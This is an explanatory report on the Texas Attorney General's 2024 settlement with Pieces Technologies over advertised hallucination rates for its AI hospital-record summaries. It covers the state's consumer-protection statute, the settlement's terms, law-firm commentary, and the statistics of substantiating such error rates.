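# The Texas Attorney General's settlement with Pieces Technologies and how lawyers read it

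## What Pieces advertised and what it agreed to

Pieces Technologies is a health-care software company from the Dallas area whose product uses generative AI to summarize hospital patients' records. On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company over the accuracy figures in its advertising. Pieces had claimed that its software had a severe error rate of less than one per 100,000. Paxton's office said the figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled the hospitals that used the product. Pieces denied this. The company paid no money and admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed to explain any accuracy figure it advertises and to make no claim it cannot support. The state relied on a general consumer-protection statute from 1973, not on a law about AI.

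### The product and the advertised rate

The software works inside the electronic health record, where a hospital keeps each patient's notes, test results and orders. It reads the record and drafts text that staff would otherwise write. The company's products include summaries of a patient's care, draft progress notes and a tool that tracks what is delaying discharge, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. On August 9, 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that the system had written more than a million summaries, covering over 72,000 hospitalized patients, within seven months of going live. Doctors, nurses and case managers were using them for shift handoffs, ward rounds and discharge planning.

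A hallucination is output of a generative AI system that is false or that its source material does not support. The source material for a medical summary is the patient's chart, so if a summary lists a blood thinner and the chart contains no such prescription, that is a hallucination. The trade site Clinical Trials Arena described a study that sorts these errors by the part of the note they fall in: patient information, history, diagnoses and procedures, instructions about medicines, and follow-up. The study also counted statements that were too general compared with the doctors' notes. These errors carry very different risks, and a vague phrase about a symptom may do no harm. Pieces therefore graded hallucinations by severity, using its own classification system, and advertised a rate for the severe ones.

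According to the settlement document, Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are numerically equal. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) noted that the rates appeared on the company's website.

A year earlier the company had published a different figure. The heading of its August 2023 press release gave a hallucination rate of "<.001", with no percent sign, and the text gave a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%". The two agree if .001 is read as a fraction, since both then mean fewer than one in 1,000. The later claim of 0.001% is a hundred times smaller, allowing up to 10 severe hallucinations in a million summaries instead of up to 1,000. The change may reflect real progress, since the company's founder and chief executive, the physician Ruben Amarasingham, said in 2023 that the error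 rate was improving rapidly and was on track to fall below one in a million summaries. Pieces also guaranteed its low hallucination rate by contract, under a program called SafeRead.

### The statute and the instrument

The Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA) is Texas's general consumer-protection law. Section 17.46 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code* prohibits false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade or commerce and gives an expressly open-ended list of 34 examples. Many are narrow, such as turning back an odometer, but two fit a claim about software performance fairly well: representing that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks, and representing that it is of a particular standard or quality when it is of another. A third covers a seller who withholds known information to induce a sale.

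The general ban does not require that the seller meant to deceive, although some of the listed examples do. Whether the seller knew the conduct was illegal is one factor in setting a penalty. The Texas Legislature pointed courts to interpretations of the equivalent federal law by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the federal courts for guidance on what counts as deceptive.

Hospitals are unusual victims in a consumer case because the act's definition of "consumer" leaves out business buyers with assets of $25 million or more. That would keep many private hospital systems from suing under the act as consumers, but not public hospitals that are part of the state or its subdivisions. The Attorney General's power does not depend on that definition. His consumer protection division can sue over any practice the act makes unlawful and can ask for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to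 $10,000 per violation.

The division can also settle without suing. Under section 17.58, it may accept an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise about future conduct from a person it believes has broken the act. The assurance goes to a district court for approval, and the state may make it conditional on refunding customers. By statute, it is not an admission of a past violation, but breaking its terms later counts as initial evidence of a violation. Pieces signed an assurance of this kind, which the state announced as a "settlement".

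### From the new enforcement team to the announcement

The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Paxton launched a team on June 4, 2024, to enforce the state's privacy laws. He had already sued Meta and Google in 2022 over facial and other biometric data, and a new state privacy act was to take effect on July 1. AI was part of the team's remit from the start. The press release, which The Katy News reprinted as *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Data Privacy and Security Initiative*, named "Tech, AI, and Other Companies" in its full title, and Paxton said in it that firms that "use artificial intelligence irresponsibly" were among those presenting risks to Texans. The team was part of the consumer protection division and could use the DTPA as well as the privacy statutes.

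The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* describes the Pieces investigation as part of this initiative, and Troutman Pepper inferred from the document that the new team's leaders had taken part. Pieces signed the assurance on August 5, two months after the launch, so the inquiry was either quick or already under way in June. Before signing, the company gave investigators an interview and what its spokesperson described to Healthcare Dive as "extensive" written documentation, including the calculations behind its rates.

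The state filed the assurance in the 191st District Court in Dallas County on August 21, as case DC-24-13476. The Texas Attorney General (2024) announced the settlement four weeks later, describing it as the first of its kind and stating that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time. Pieces objected the same day, saying the announcement misrepresented what the company had signed.

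The assurance's five-year term begins when the court approves it. Neither the announcement nor the press coverage gives the approval date, but if the judge approved the assurance between the filing and the announcement, the term ends between August 21 and September 18, 2029.

### The terms, paragraph by paragraph

In paragraphs 12 to 14, the state sets out the advertised rates and alleges that the company's claims "may have violated" the DTPA. Paxton's office used stronger language in its announcement, writing that its investigation had "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", but two sentences later it said the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". Paragraph 15 records the company's denial. The document contains no finding by a judge that the rate was wrong, and no alternative figure from the state for the true rate.

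The most specific duty is in paragraph 17, on advertising. If Pieces uses a metric or benchmark to market its products, it must clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. It may instead engage an independent auditor, which could suit a company unwilling to publish its method. The paragraph does not bar Pieces from advertising a hallucination rate or require its software to meet a set level of accuracy.

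An invented example shows what the disclosure route involves. Suppose an advertisement reads, in full: "Severe hallucination rate under 1 per 100,000." A reader cannot tell what "severe" covers, who decided which errors qualified, or even what the 100,000 are, since they could be summaries, sentences or single facts. A version written to satisfy paragraph 17 might run as follows:

> Our severe hallucination rate is under 1 per 100,000 summaries. A "severe hallucination" is a statement that the patient's record does not support and that could lead staff to give, change or withhold treatment in a way likely to cause serious harm. From January to June we checked 1,000,000 summaries from eight hospitals. Software compared each summary with the patient's record, and a physician read every summary it flagged. The physicians confirmed two severe hallucinations.

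The definition, figures and procedure in this example are made up and do not describe Pieces' product. The longer text makes the same claim as the short one, but gives a hospital enough detail to question it. For instance, an attentive buyer would notice that no physician read the summaries the software passed, so the count leaves out any errors the software missed. The disclosure would also have to be conspicuous, which presumably rules out putting the short claim in a headline and the explanation in a footnote.

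Paragraph 18 bans false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about the products. In advertising law, substantiation is the support an advertiser must have for a factual claim. The company therefore needs evidence for a figure as well as a description of where it came from. If it fully disclosed how it got a figure from a weak test, it could meet paragraph 17 and still violate paragraph 18.

Paragraph 19 concerns customers, and applies whether or not the company advertises any metric. Pieces must give hospitals documentation on these points, which The HIPAA Journal set out in its summary of the agreement:

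- the types of data or models used to train the products
- the products' intended purpose and uses
- known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients and to health-care providers
- misuses that could make inaccurate output or harm more likely

The duty covers current and future customers. It appears to be the basis for the announcement's statement that Pieces would ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on the software. The company can directly provide only documentation, and whether staff see it depends on the hospital. In the announcement, Paxton separately told hospitals to consider whether AI products are appropriate and to train their employees.

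Pieces's remaining duties are to notify its directors and employees of the assurance and, under paragraph 21, to report under oath on its compliance. The sworn reports may be the most burdensome part of the agreement for a company like Pieces, because a false statement under oath is more serious than a careless line on a website.

Paragraph 31 lets Pieces request rescission of the five-year assurance after one year from the effective date. In a statement carried by Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the Attorney General's office could rescind the assurance "upon request" and that a five-year expiry was itself "not the norm". Pieces cannot end the assurance on its own. Section 17.58 recognizes rescission by agreement of the parties, and otherwise only a court can void an assurance, for good cause.

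The assurance does not require Pieces to pay a civil penalty or refund any hospital, although the statute would have allowed the state to seek a penalty in court and negotiate refunds. The Texas Attorney General still counted the case as a success, listing it in a later summary of the privacy team's first year alongside settlements of $1.4 billion with Meta and $1.375 billion with Google.

### The sale to Smarter Technologies

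On September 30, 2025, a little over a year after the assurance became public, Smarter Technologies announced that it had acquired Pieces. Smarter Technologies is a Dallas company that sells software and services to help hospitals bill and collect payment. According to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution*, it was formed in May 2025 through a merger of three companies, and the investment firm New Mountain Capital had a stake in it. By the time of the sale, Pieces' software had produced more than 10 million clinical documents, ten times the total Pieces had publicized in 2023.

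The announcement of the sale does not mention the assurance, but the duties survived the change of owner because the assurance has clauses that bind the company's successors. Smarter Technologies combined Pieces' note-writing software with its own AI in a new product, SmarterNotes, and advertised that in its notes "Every detail is accurate, complete, and aligned with best practice standards". That claim cites no metric, so it would not trigger the disclosure rule in paragraph 17. If the successor clauses cover the combined product, however, paragraph 18 would require the company to have support for the claim.

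The earliest date for requesting rescission probably fell in August or September 2025, just before the sale. No report of a rescission or modification appears to have been published since, though either could be on the docket of the 191st District Court without having been reported. The assurance runs until 2029 unless the parties or the court end it early.

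## Whether the settlement sets a precedent

A legal precedent is a court's decision on a disputed question that later courts must follow or at least weigh. The Pieces settlement is not one, because no court decided whether the company's advertising was deceptive. Many lawyers nevertheless treated it as a landmark. The law firm Hendershot Cowart used the heading "Setting Precedent", and McDermott Will & Emery, in *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement*, described it as a wake-up call for health technology companies.

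Most of the commentary consists of client alerts, short articles in which law firms explain legal events to current and prospective clients. Kelley Drye published *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) on the day of the announcement. Holland & Knight (2024) followed two days later, and most of the other dated alerts appeared within a month. The firms drew on the same two documents, the Attorney General's press release and the assurance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent sources.

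### The case for treating it as a model

The firms mainly argue that states can already police AI marketing without an AI law. An advertised hallucination rate describes a product's quality, and the DTPA bans misleading statements about quality in any trade. The act has no exception for new technology. The difficulty of measuring AI errors does not help the seller either, because a company that cannot support a figure can leave it out of the advertisement. Manatt, in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, called the case a reminder that "states do not need new legislation to regulate the use of AI". Goodwin, in *Texas AG Reaches First-of-Its-Kind Settlement With Healthcare AI Company* (2024), made a similar point, contrasting Texas with Colorado, which had passed a dedicated AI act.

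The theory predated the Pieces case. Manatt noted that the Massachusetts Attorney General had issued guidance in April 2024 warning that misrepresenting an AI system's reliability violates that state's consumer-protection law. Two attorneys general had therefore read similar statutes the same way, though both had an interest in reading their own powers broadly.

The argument is strong for advertising and weaker for anything beyond it. Texas objected to what Pieces claimed about its software, and the state would have had no such complaint against a company that honestly advertised a poor error rate. Manatt's phrase "the use of AI" covers more than advertising. The firm also had privacy and antidiscrimination laws in mind, but the Pieces case did not involve them. Texas has since adopted its own AI statute, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Chambers' *AI Governance in the States* (2026)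 lists prohibited harmful uses and protections for individuals and children among the statute's subjects, so the new law mostly covers matters that a ban on false advertising does not.

McDermott Will & Emery described the steps Pieces agreed to as a "starting point" for good practice at other AI companies, and recommended that compliance programs include similar testing and documentation. A developer that defines each metric and records how it calculated the result will at least have something to show an investigator. The firm also thought the customer disclosures might preview the requirements of future AI laws, and cited Colorado's act as an example. This advice holds whether or not the assurance legally binds anyone else.

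Hogan Lovells, in *Texas AG uses consumer protection law*, pointed out that the state used a consumer-protection law against Pieces even though the company sold to hospitals, not to the public. This may be the most important feature of the case for the many AI companies that sell only to other businesses, because they could easily have assumed that such a law did not apply to them.

### Four versions of "first"

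The state and the firms made different claims about what was new:

- The Texas Attorney General announced a "first-of-its-kind" investigation of generative AI in health care.
- Hogan Lovells wrote of a "first-for-Texas" settlement with a generative AI company that uses patient data and supplies health-care facilities.
- Troutman Pepper's lawyers, in Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), called it the first attorney general settlement under a state consumer-protection act to involve generative AI.
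- Manatt called it the first state attorney general settlement over deceptive marketing of AI software, whether generative or not.

Manatt's version is the easiest to disprove, because one earlier settlement in another state over the marketing of older, non-generative software would refute it but not the other three. None of the three firms described a search for earlier cases. Singer and colleagues attributed the label to the state, as did Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Being first gives a settlement no extra legal weight.

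The Law360 article also misstates how long the obligations last, saying that Pieces must answer the state's demands for proof of compliance "for an indefinite period". The term is five years, as McDermott Will & Emery and Hogan Lovells both reported. According to McDermott Will & Emery, Pieces may ask for changes at any time, and changes in the law, AI technology or industry standards can be grounds for a change or early rescission, which suggests that the parties expected the terms to become outdated.

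### The company's objection, tested against the text

Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it believed it had accurately stated its hallucination rate. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces called the press release "wholly inconsistent with" the agreement.

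In its longer statement in Legal Newsline, Pieces made two objections that readers can check against the assurance. It said the assurance "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products" and "focuses solely" on how the company reported hallucination rates. Pieces added that no evidence showed any risk to the public interest, and that it had signed to demonstrate leadership and advance discussion of how to regulate clinical AI.

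The company was largely right about the allegations. In the assurance, the state complains only about advertised accuracy, whereas the press release announced allegations about "accuracy and safety". The state's investigation "found" deception, but that was the conclusion of one party to a dispute.

The objection does not hold for the settlement's promises. According to McDermott Will & Emery, paragraph 19 requires Pieces to tell customers about risks that include physical injury from inaccurate output. That is a safety disclosure, even if the document uses another word for it. Paragraph 18 also covers much more than hallucination rates. In Goodwin's summary, it bans misrepresentations about reliability, testing and monitoring methods, and training data, and requires Pieces to disclose financial arrangements with people who endorse its products. None of the allegations concern paid endorsements,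 so the state may have taken that term from a standard list.

The Attorney General's office and Pieces each emphasized the part of the settlement that suited them. The office presented an accusation as a finding, and Pieces described the whole agreement as if it were as narrow as that accusation.

Several commentators did not distinguish the assurance from the press release. State AG Report's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG* says the assurance alleges that Pieces deceived hospitals about safety, but that language comes from the press release. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports the state's view that the company had "potentially harmed patients", which the assurance does not allege. Fox's trade press article, *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, likewise describes allegations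 that the tools had put patient safety at risk. Someone who read only these accounts would think the state had alleged more in the assurance than it did.

### Whether the state needs a deceived consumer

Hogan Lovells' point about hospitals raises the question of whether Texas can enforce a consumer-protection law when no consumer was deceived. The settlement left that question open, but the wording of the act favors the state. Section 17.46(a) bans deceptive acts in "any trade or commerce" and does not mention consumers. Section 17.45 defines trade and commerce to include the advertising of any service and any trade that even indirectly affects the people of Texas. Section 17.47 lets the state sue when it has reason to believe that someone is violating the act and that a suit would be in the public interest. None of these provisions requires that a buyer be deceived or rely on the claim,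 or that anyone lose money.

The rules for private lawsuits are much stricter. Under section 17.50, only a "consumer" can sue. A consumer who sues over deception must have relied on one of the practices in the act's list of examples, and must have suffered economic loss or mental anguish as a result. The Attorney General can proceed under either the general ban or the listed examples, according to *Texas*, a treatise chapter on the act. Since the legislature included a consumer requirement for private suits but not for the Attorney General's, a court would probably conclude that it intended the difference.

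Goodwin's alert could mislead readers because it describes the DTPA as prohibiting, among other things, statements that a person "knows" to be materially misleading. The statute's general ban does not require knowledge, so a company that sincerely believed its stated error rate was accurate could still violate it.

Pieces could reasonably have argued that a disagreement between a software company and its hospital customers falls outside the act's purpose. Section 17.44 requires courts to interpret the act to protect consumers, and the $25 million asset limit suggests that the legislature expected large businesses to look after themselves. The argument would have been weaker if any of the four hospitals was public and therefore exempt from the limit. The state could also have replied that the patients had no say in choosing the software that summarized their records.

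Two defense lawyers have questioned the state's broad reading, though they did not discuss Pieces. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, wrote that the Attorney General claims the power to pursue deception even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed by it. They were not neutral, since their firm had represented Google against Texas. They also reported that TikTok was contesting whether users of a free platform are "consumers". An intermediate court rejected TikTok's request to intervene in January 2026, but as of February the Texas Supreme Court had not considered the question.

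Texas's December 2025 lawsuit against Epic Systems, the health-records company behind the MyChart patient portal, is a closer parallel to Pieces. The suit mainly alleges anticompetitive conduct, but it includes a DTPA claim about Epic's advertising to and dealings with hospitals and health-care providers. Bracewell and Syed pointed out that Texas never mentions consumers in this claim. If Epic contests the claim and an appeals court rules on it, the ruling will set the precedent for companies that sell to hospitals that the Pieces settlement did not set.

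Companies based outside Texas have other defenses. In January 2025, Google persuaded an appeals court that Texas courts lacked jurisdiction over one of the state's cases, partly because employees had directed the disputed statements from outside Texas. Pieces could hardly have made that argument, because its headquarters is in the Dallas area.

### Penalties and private claims

The act sets a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation but does not define how to count violations when the deception is a figure on a website. The maximum would be $40,000 if each of four hospital customers counted as one violation, but it could be far higher if every page view or sales presentation counted. Bracewell and Syed complained that the state can seek penalties with no link to the number of people affected, and noted that technology cases tend to settle before anyone litigates the amount.

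Pieces Technologies' decision to sign is weak evidence of whether its advertised rate was accurate. An agreement with no payment and no admission could appeal equally to a company that expected to lose and to one that expected to win but wanted to avoid years in court.

The settlement left others free to sue under the act, as section 17.58 provides, but a hospital would have found such a claim hard to bring. The asset limit bars large private hospitals and any business they own or control, such as a small clinic. Section 17.49 exempts transactions worth more than $500,000, as well as claims under written contracts worth more than $100,000 if the buyer had its own lawyer in the negotiations. Hospital software contracts could well exceed either amount.

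The deadline for suing under the act has probably passed too. Plaintiffs generally have two years from the date they discovered, or should have discovered, the deception, so a hospital that learned of the problem from the September 2024 announcement would have had until September 2026. Patients were never well placed to sue under the act, because they did not buy the software and section 17.49 excludes most claims for bodily injury. A hospital unhappy with the error rate would have done better to rely on the guarantee in its contract with Pieces.

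A defendant might also try to use the $500,000 exemption against the state, since the exemption has no express exception for suits by the Attorney General. The state could answer that its claim arises from advertising rather than from a particular transaction, and that the exemption refers to payment by a "consumer", which a large private hospital is not.

### What the assurance binds Pieces to, and why it binds no one else

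The assurance has legal force against Pieces because a breach is prima facie evidence of a DTPA violation, which means it proves the violation unless Pieces rebuts it. Suppose Pieces and a company with no such settlement each advertise an error rate without explaining how they calculated it. Texas would have to prove that the other company's advertisement was deceptive. In a case against Pieces, it could start by proving that the explanation was missing, and Pieces would then have to show why the advertisement was not deceptive.

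The rule makes sense because the statute attaches few other consequences to an assurance. The company settles without admitting anything, and section 17.58 sets no separate fine for breaking the promise. If a breach had no effect on a later case, the state would have given up its lawsuit for nothing. Under the rule, a breach makes it easier for the state to prove a violation and then seek the ordinary penalties.

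It is less clear how final the settlement is for past conduct. Holland & Knight described it as including a release, in which the state gave up claims based on the company's advertised metrics, but Section 17.58 allows matters closed by an assurance to be "reopened at any time". If Texas tried to revive the case, a court would have to decide whether the release or the statute prevails.

Other companies did not agree to the assurance, so it cannot bind them. Court approval does not change this, because section 17.58 sets no test for the judge to apply and nobody argues the opposing case when both parties ask for the same outcome. Even a contested judgment from a Dallas trial court would not have bound other courts, since only appellate decisions can.

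Texas also uses assurances for ordinary disputes. The Texas Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2019) settled a dispute over fuel prices at Hans Chevron, a gas station. It stipulates that neither the state nor the court approves of the station's business practices. The Pieces assurance has a similar clause in paragraph 25, covering the company's past, current and future practices. This limits McDermott Will & Emery's advice, because a developer can copy the terms as a sensible precaution but cannot cite them as a standard that Texas has approved.

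The terms may also demand more than the law does. Manatt called them "heightened requirements", and a company can agree to duties that no court would have imposed. The DTPA bans deceptive advertising, but it does not expressly require every seller to publish the method behind every metric. Singer and colleagues cautiously treated the terms as a sign of what enforcers may believe the law requires. They also suggested using the terms as questions for vetting vendors, which may be their best use. Even without a legal precedent, a hospital can ask any supplier how it defines a severe error and who counted the errors.

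### Later commentary

The most substantial later discussion of the case, Darch's *New Sheriff in Town?* (2026), appeared in a journal for compliance officers and called Pieces the "most significant example of state AI enforcement to date". No law-review article devoted to the case appears to exist. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) also described state attorneys general as the leading enforcers against AI companies, working largely through existing law. The case had prompted the prediction that states would not wait for AI statutes, and that prediction held up regardless of the case's legal status.

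Darch explains more carefully than most of the early alerts that an assurance involves no admission and leaves room for further action by the state. Darch also expects similar facts to fall under newer AI laws, some with much larger penalties. Texas's AI act allows penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. If states bring similar cases under the newer laws, Pieces will become a less useful guide to what a company risks.

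The article overstates the case in two places. It calls the matter "Texas AG v. Pieces Technologies", which sounds like a contested lawsuit, although the filing was a request for a court to approve an agreement. It also reports that the state accused Pieces of advertising its rates without enough substantiation. The assurance forbids unsubstantiated claims in future, but the state alleged that the rates already advertised may have been "false, misleading, or deceptive". The difference affects what the state would have had to prove, because a figure can lack adequate support and still be correct.

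No lawyer appears to have published a critique of the Pieces case itself, but this is only weak evidence that the case was sound. Client alerts are partly advertising, as the notices on Goodwin's and Hogan Lovells' alerts acknowledge, and a firm that sells compliance advice has little reason to tell readers that a settlement does not affect them.

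## Whether the advertised hallucination rate could be substantiated

Neither side has published enough evidence to show whether Pieces' advertised rate was accurate. The Attorney General's office called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" but gave no measurement of its own, and it did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated. Pieces insisted that the rate was accurate. It had given investigators its method and calculations, but the only public account of the method is a spokesperson's short description.

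Pieces also told The HIPAA Journal that no industry-wide severity scale existed for hallucinations in summaries of hospital care. That explains why the company built its own, but it could still have measured its hallucination rate poorly on that scale. The lack of a standard also weakens the company's 2023 claim that its severe hallucination rate was "industry leading". Pieces could have supported that comparison only by applying its own scale to competitors' summaries, and nothing it has published suggests that it did.

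### How Pieces measured the rate

The spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company's system picks summaries at random for review. An "adversarial" AI, which looks for faults in another system's output, checks the summaries against the medical records and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, corrects any severe errors, and comments on the changes.

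This is a reasonable design. Random selection stops the company from choosing easy cases, and the AI screen spares physicians from reading the whole sample. The screen is also the weak point, because the errors it misses are not counted. If the AI catches half of the severe errors, the true rate is twice the measured one, even if the physicians judge every flagged summary correctly.

Pieces also credited adversarial AI, along with human supervision, with keeping the rate low. If the same model both caught errors and measured the rate, any error it could not recognize would stay in the summary and go uncounted. Pieces has not said publicly whether it used separate models, or whether an error still counts after a physician corrects it. If corrected errors are excluded, the rate reflects the physician's work as well as the software's.

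### What counts as one severe error

The result depends heavily on the definition of "severe". Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied AI-written notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* and classed a hallucination as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Abridge, which sells AI note-taking software, uses a narrower definition in its white paper *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*. Its scale classes an error as "major" if it would most likely make care worse or has a real chance of causing substantial harm, and includes a "moderate" level below that.

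Suppose a summary wrongly schedules a routine blood test for six weeks after discharge instead of twelve. Asgari and colleagues' reviewers would probably call the error major, because it changes the patient's management. On Abridge's scale it would probably be moderate, because an early blood test is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Reviewers can apply a severity scale fairly consistently once they have practiced. In a Geneva study, *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), reviewers annotated 36 AI-written discharge summaries using a list of 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement improved over two rounds and was good for severity. A company's own scale is therefore not arbitrary just because the company wrote it. But readers of an advertisement do not see the scale and will take "severe" in its ordinary sense. If Pieces defined the word much more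 narrowly, its advertisement could have been misleading even if its arithmetic was right.

The unit matters as much as the definition. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. At that length, a tool that made one severe error per 100,000 sentences would make one in about every 3,500 summaries. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on detecting medical hallucinations, notes that one sentence of a discharge summary can contain several factual claims, so a rate per claim could look even lower than a rate per sentence. Pieces didn't give a unit for its advertised rate, but it probably meant summaries, since its chief executive had stated his 2023 target in summaries.

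### How the figure changed in 2023

The August 2023 press release put the severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. By November it was "under 0.001%", according to Dallas Innovates' *Irving’s Pieces Technologies Launches ‘Sculpted AI’ for Health Systems*. Pieces Technologies' announcement, *Pieces Pioneers "Sculpted AI" for Health Systems using Amazon Bedrock*, described this as an "observed" rate.

Pieces had drafted over 2 million summaries by then. In 2 million summaries, a rate of 0.1% would mean 2,000 severe errors, and a rate of 0.001% would mean 20.

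The software may have improved, as the chief executive had said it was doing, or Pieces may have narrowed its definition of a severe error. Someone may also have mistakenly added a percent sign to the ".001" in the August heading, which would turn one in 1,000 into one in 100,000. The matching digits make this mistake plausible, but the public sources do not show which explanation is correct. The true rate may not have changed, because both figures are upper limits and a rate of 0.0005% would have met either one.

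A misplaced percent sign in August or November would not fully explain the advertising that Texas investigated, because "less than 1 per 100,000" contains no percent sign. If the figure began as a typing error, the company later restated it in a different form without noticing the mistake. The calculations that Pieces gave investigators should have settled the question, but neither side has released them.

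### How much checking the claim needs

Pieces has not published its sample size, but the calculations below estimate how large the sample had to be. They are illustrations and do not come from Pieces or the state.

If the true rate is one severe error per 100,000 summaries, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries contain no severe errors is 0.99999^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. A company that checks 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and finds no severe errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 per 100,000. A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* checks with no errors.

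The requirement grows if the reviewers find any errors, or if the AI screen misses some:

| Severe errors confirmed | Summaries needed if the screen catches all severe errors | Summaries needed if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 300,000 | about 600,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 | about 949,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 | about 1,260,000 |

A company that confirmed two severe errors in a million summaries could support the advertised rate if its screen caught every severe error, but not if it caught only half.

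Pieces had enough summaries to draw a sample of 300,000, which was about 15% of its output by November 2023 and under 6% of the 5.4 million summaries that Fierce Healthcare reported in September 2024. Physicians could not have read them all closely. According to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*, a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel found that a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 people working full time for a year. Looking only for severe errors would be faster, but Pieces would still have needed some kind of automatic screen.

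It is hard to measure how many errors the screen misses. Physicians could read some of the summaries that it passed, but if they read 1,000 and found no severe errors, they could use the rule of three to rule out only rates above 3 per 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised limit. A more practical test is to plant known errors in summaries and count how many the AI flags.

Abridge reported a test of roughly this kind. On an internal benchmark that included deliberately altered claims, its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims and OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 82%. If a screen caught 82% of severe errors, the true rate would be only about 1.2 times the measured one. For Pieces' measured rate to be ten times too low, its screen would have had to miss nine in ten severe errors. But Abridge was testing its own product, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes naturally.

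### What studies of other systems found

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with GPT-4, each on 25 transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, varying the instructions and steps for writing the notes. This produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of these (44%) as major. Major hallucinations therefore appeared in only 0.65% of all sentences, but there were about 19 per 100 notes.

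These numbers cannot refute Pieces' claim. The study tested GPT-4 on conversations, while Pieces' system works from hospital charts. It also used a broad definition of "major" and counted hallucinations by sentence. Its average combines good and bad setups. One experiment produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes and the best produced one, so the average is not a good guide to what GPT-4 could do.

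One major hallucination in 25 notes is still a rate of 4%, 4,000 times the limit that Pieces advertised. Different definitions and a second round of checking could account for much of that difference, but a buyer would have good reason to ask for the evidence. The study was not disinterested either, since TORTUS, which sells AI note-taking tools to clinicians, presents it as its own work, and the results support the company's method for reducing errors.

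The study by UMass Amherst and Mendel tested a task closer to Pieces', because the models summarized detailed medical notes. Fox reported that 21 of GPT-4o's 50 summaries contained incorrect information, and that Meta's Llama-3 made 19 such errors. These counts include errors of any severity, so they cannot be compared with a severe hallucination rate.

More recent evidence comes from a 24-bed unit at Stanford, where 11 physicians received AI-written discharge summaries every morning for 10 weeks from August 2025 and were free to ignore them (Stanford University, 2026). According to epocrates' summary of the published results, *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the physicians used AI text in their final note for 57% of 384 discharges. Of the 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, 88% had no potential for harm, 1% had potential for moderate harm, and none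 had potential for severe harm.

The Stanford result is encouraging for AI summaries in general, but it is little help in judging a claim like Pieces'. With no severe cases in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 3,000 times the advertised limit. Bednarczyk and colleagues used 36 summaries from only four patients, and they aimed to develop a way of assessing risk, not to estimate how often severe errors occur. Studies this small can identify common problems but cannot measure an error rate as low as the one Pieces advertised.

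Combining studies would not help much while researchers define hallucination differently. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool the sources' results, partly because their definitions of hallucination varied. Only five of the sources had tested models or studied hallucinations directly.

A hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions. Asgari and colleagues found 286 major omissions, more than three times the number of major hallucinations, and epocrates described missing details as the main remaining concern at Stanford. A summary that omits a drug allergy may be as dangerous as one that invents a prescription, but the omission would not affect the rate that Pieces advertised.

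None of this research shows that the rate was wrong. Texas may have found a calculation error, or only a small sample or an untested screen, which would leave the figure unsupported but not necessarily false. Inadequate testing can be enough to bring a case, and the FTC has pursued companies for advertising AI accuracy they had not properly tested.

### Auditors and testing laboratories

Under the auditor option in paragraph 17, an independent third party could check the figure. Fox quoted the wording, which would have the auditor "assess, measure or substantiate" the products' performance. A good auditor could examine the definition of "severe", draw a fresh sample and plant errors to test the AI screen. In 2023, Pieces said it audited its guaranteed rates through SafeRead, its own program. No independent audit of the rate appears to be public.

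An auditor, like Pieces, would need access to hundreds of thousands of summaries and the patient records behind them. The audit would be expensive, and the result would apply only to the version of the software tested. Pieces might find it cheaper to explain its method or advertise a higher error rate. About 3,000 error-free summaries would be enough to support the claim it made in August 2023 of fewer than one severe error per 1,000 summaries.

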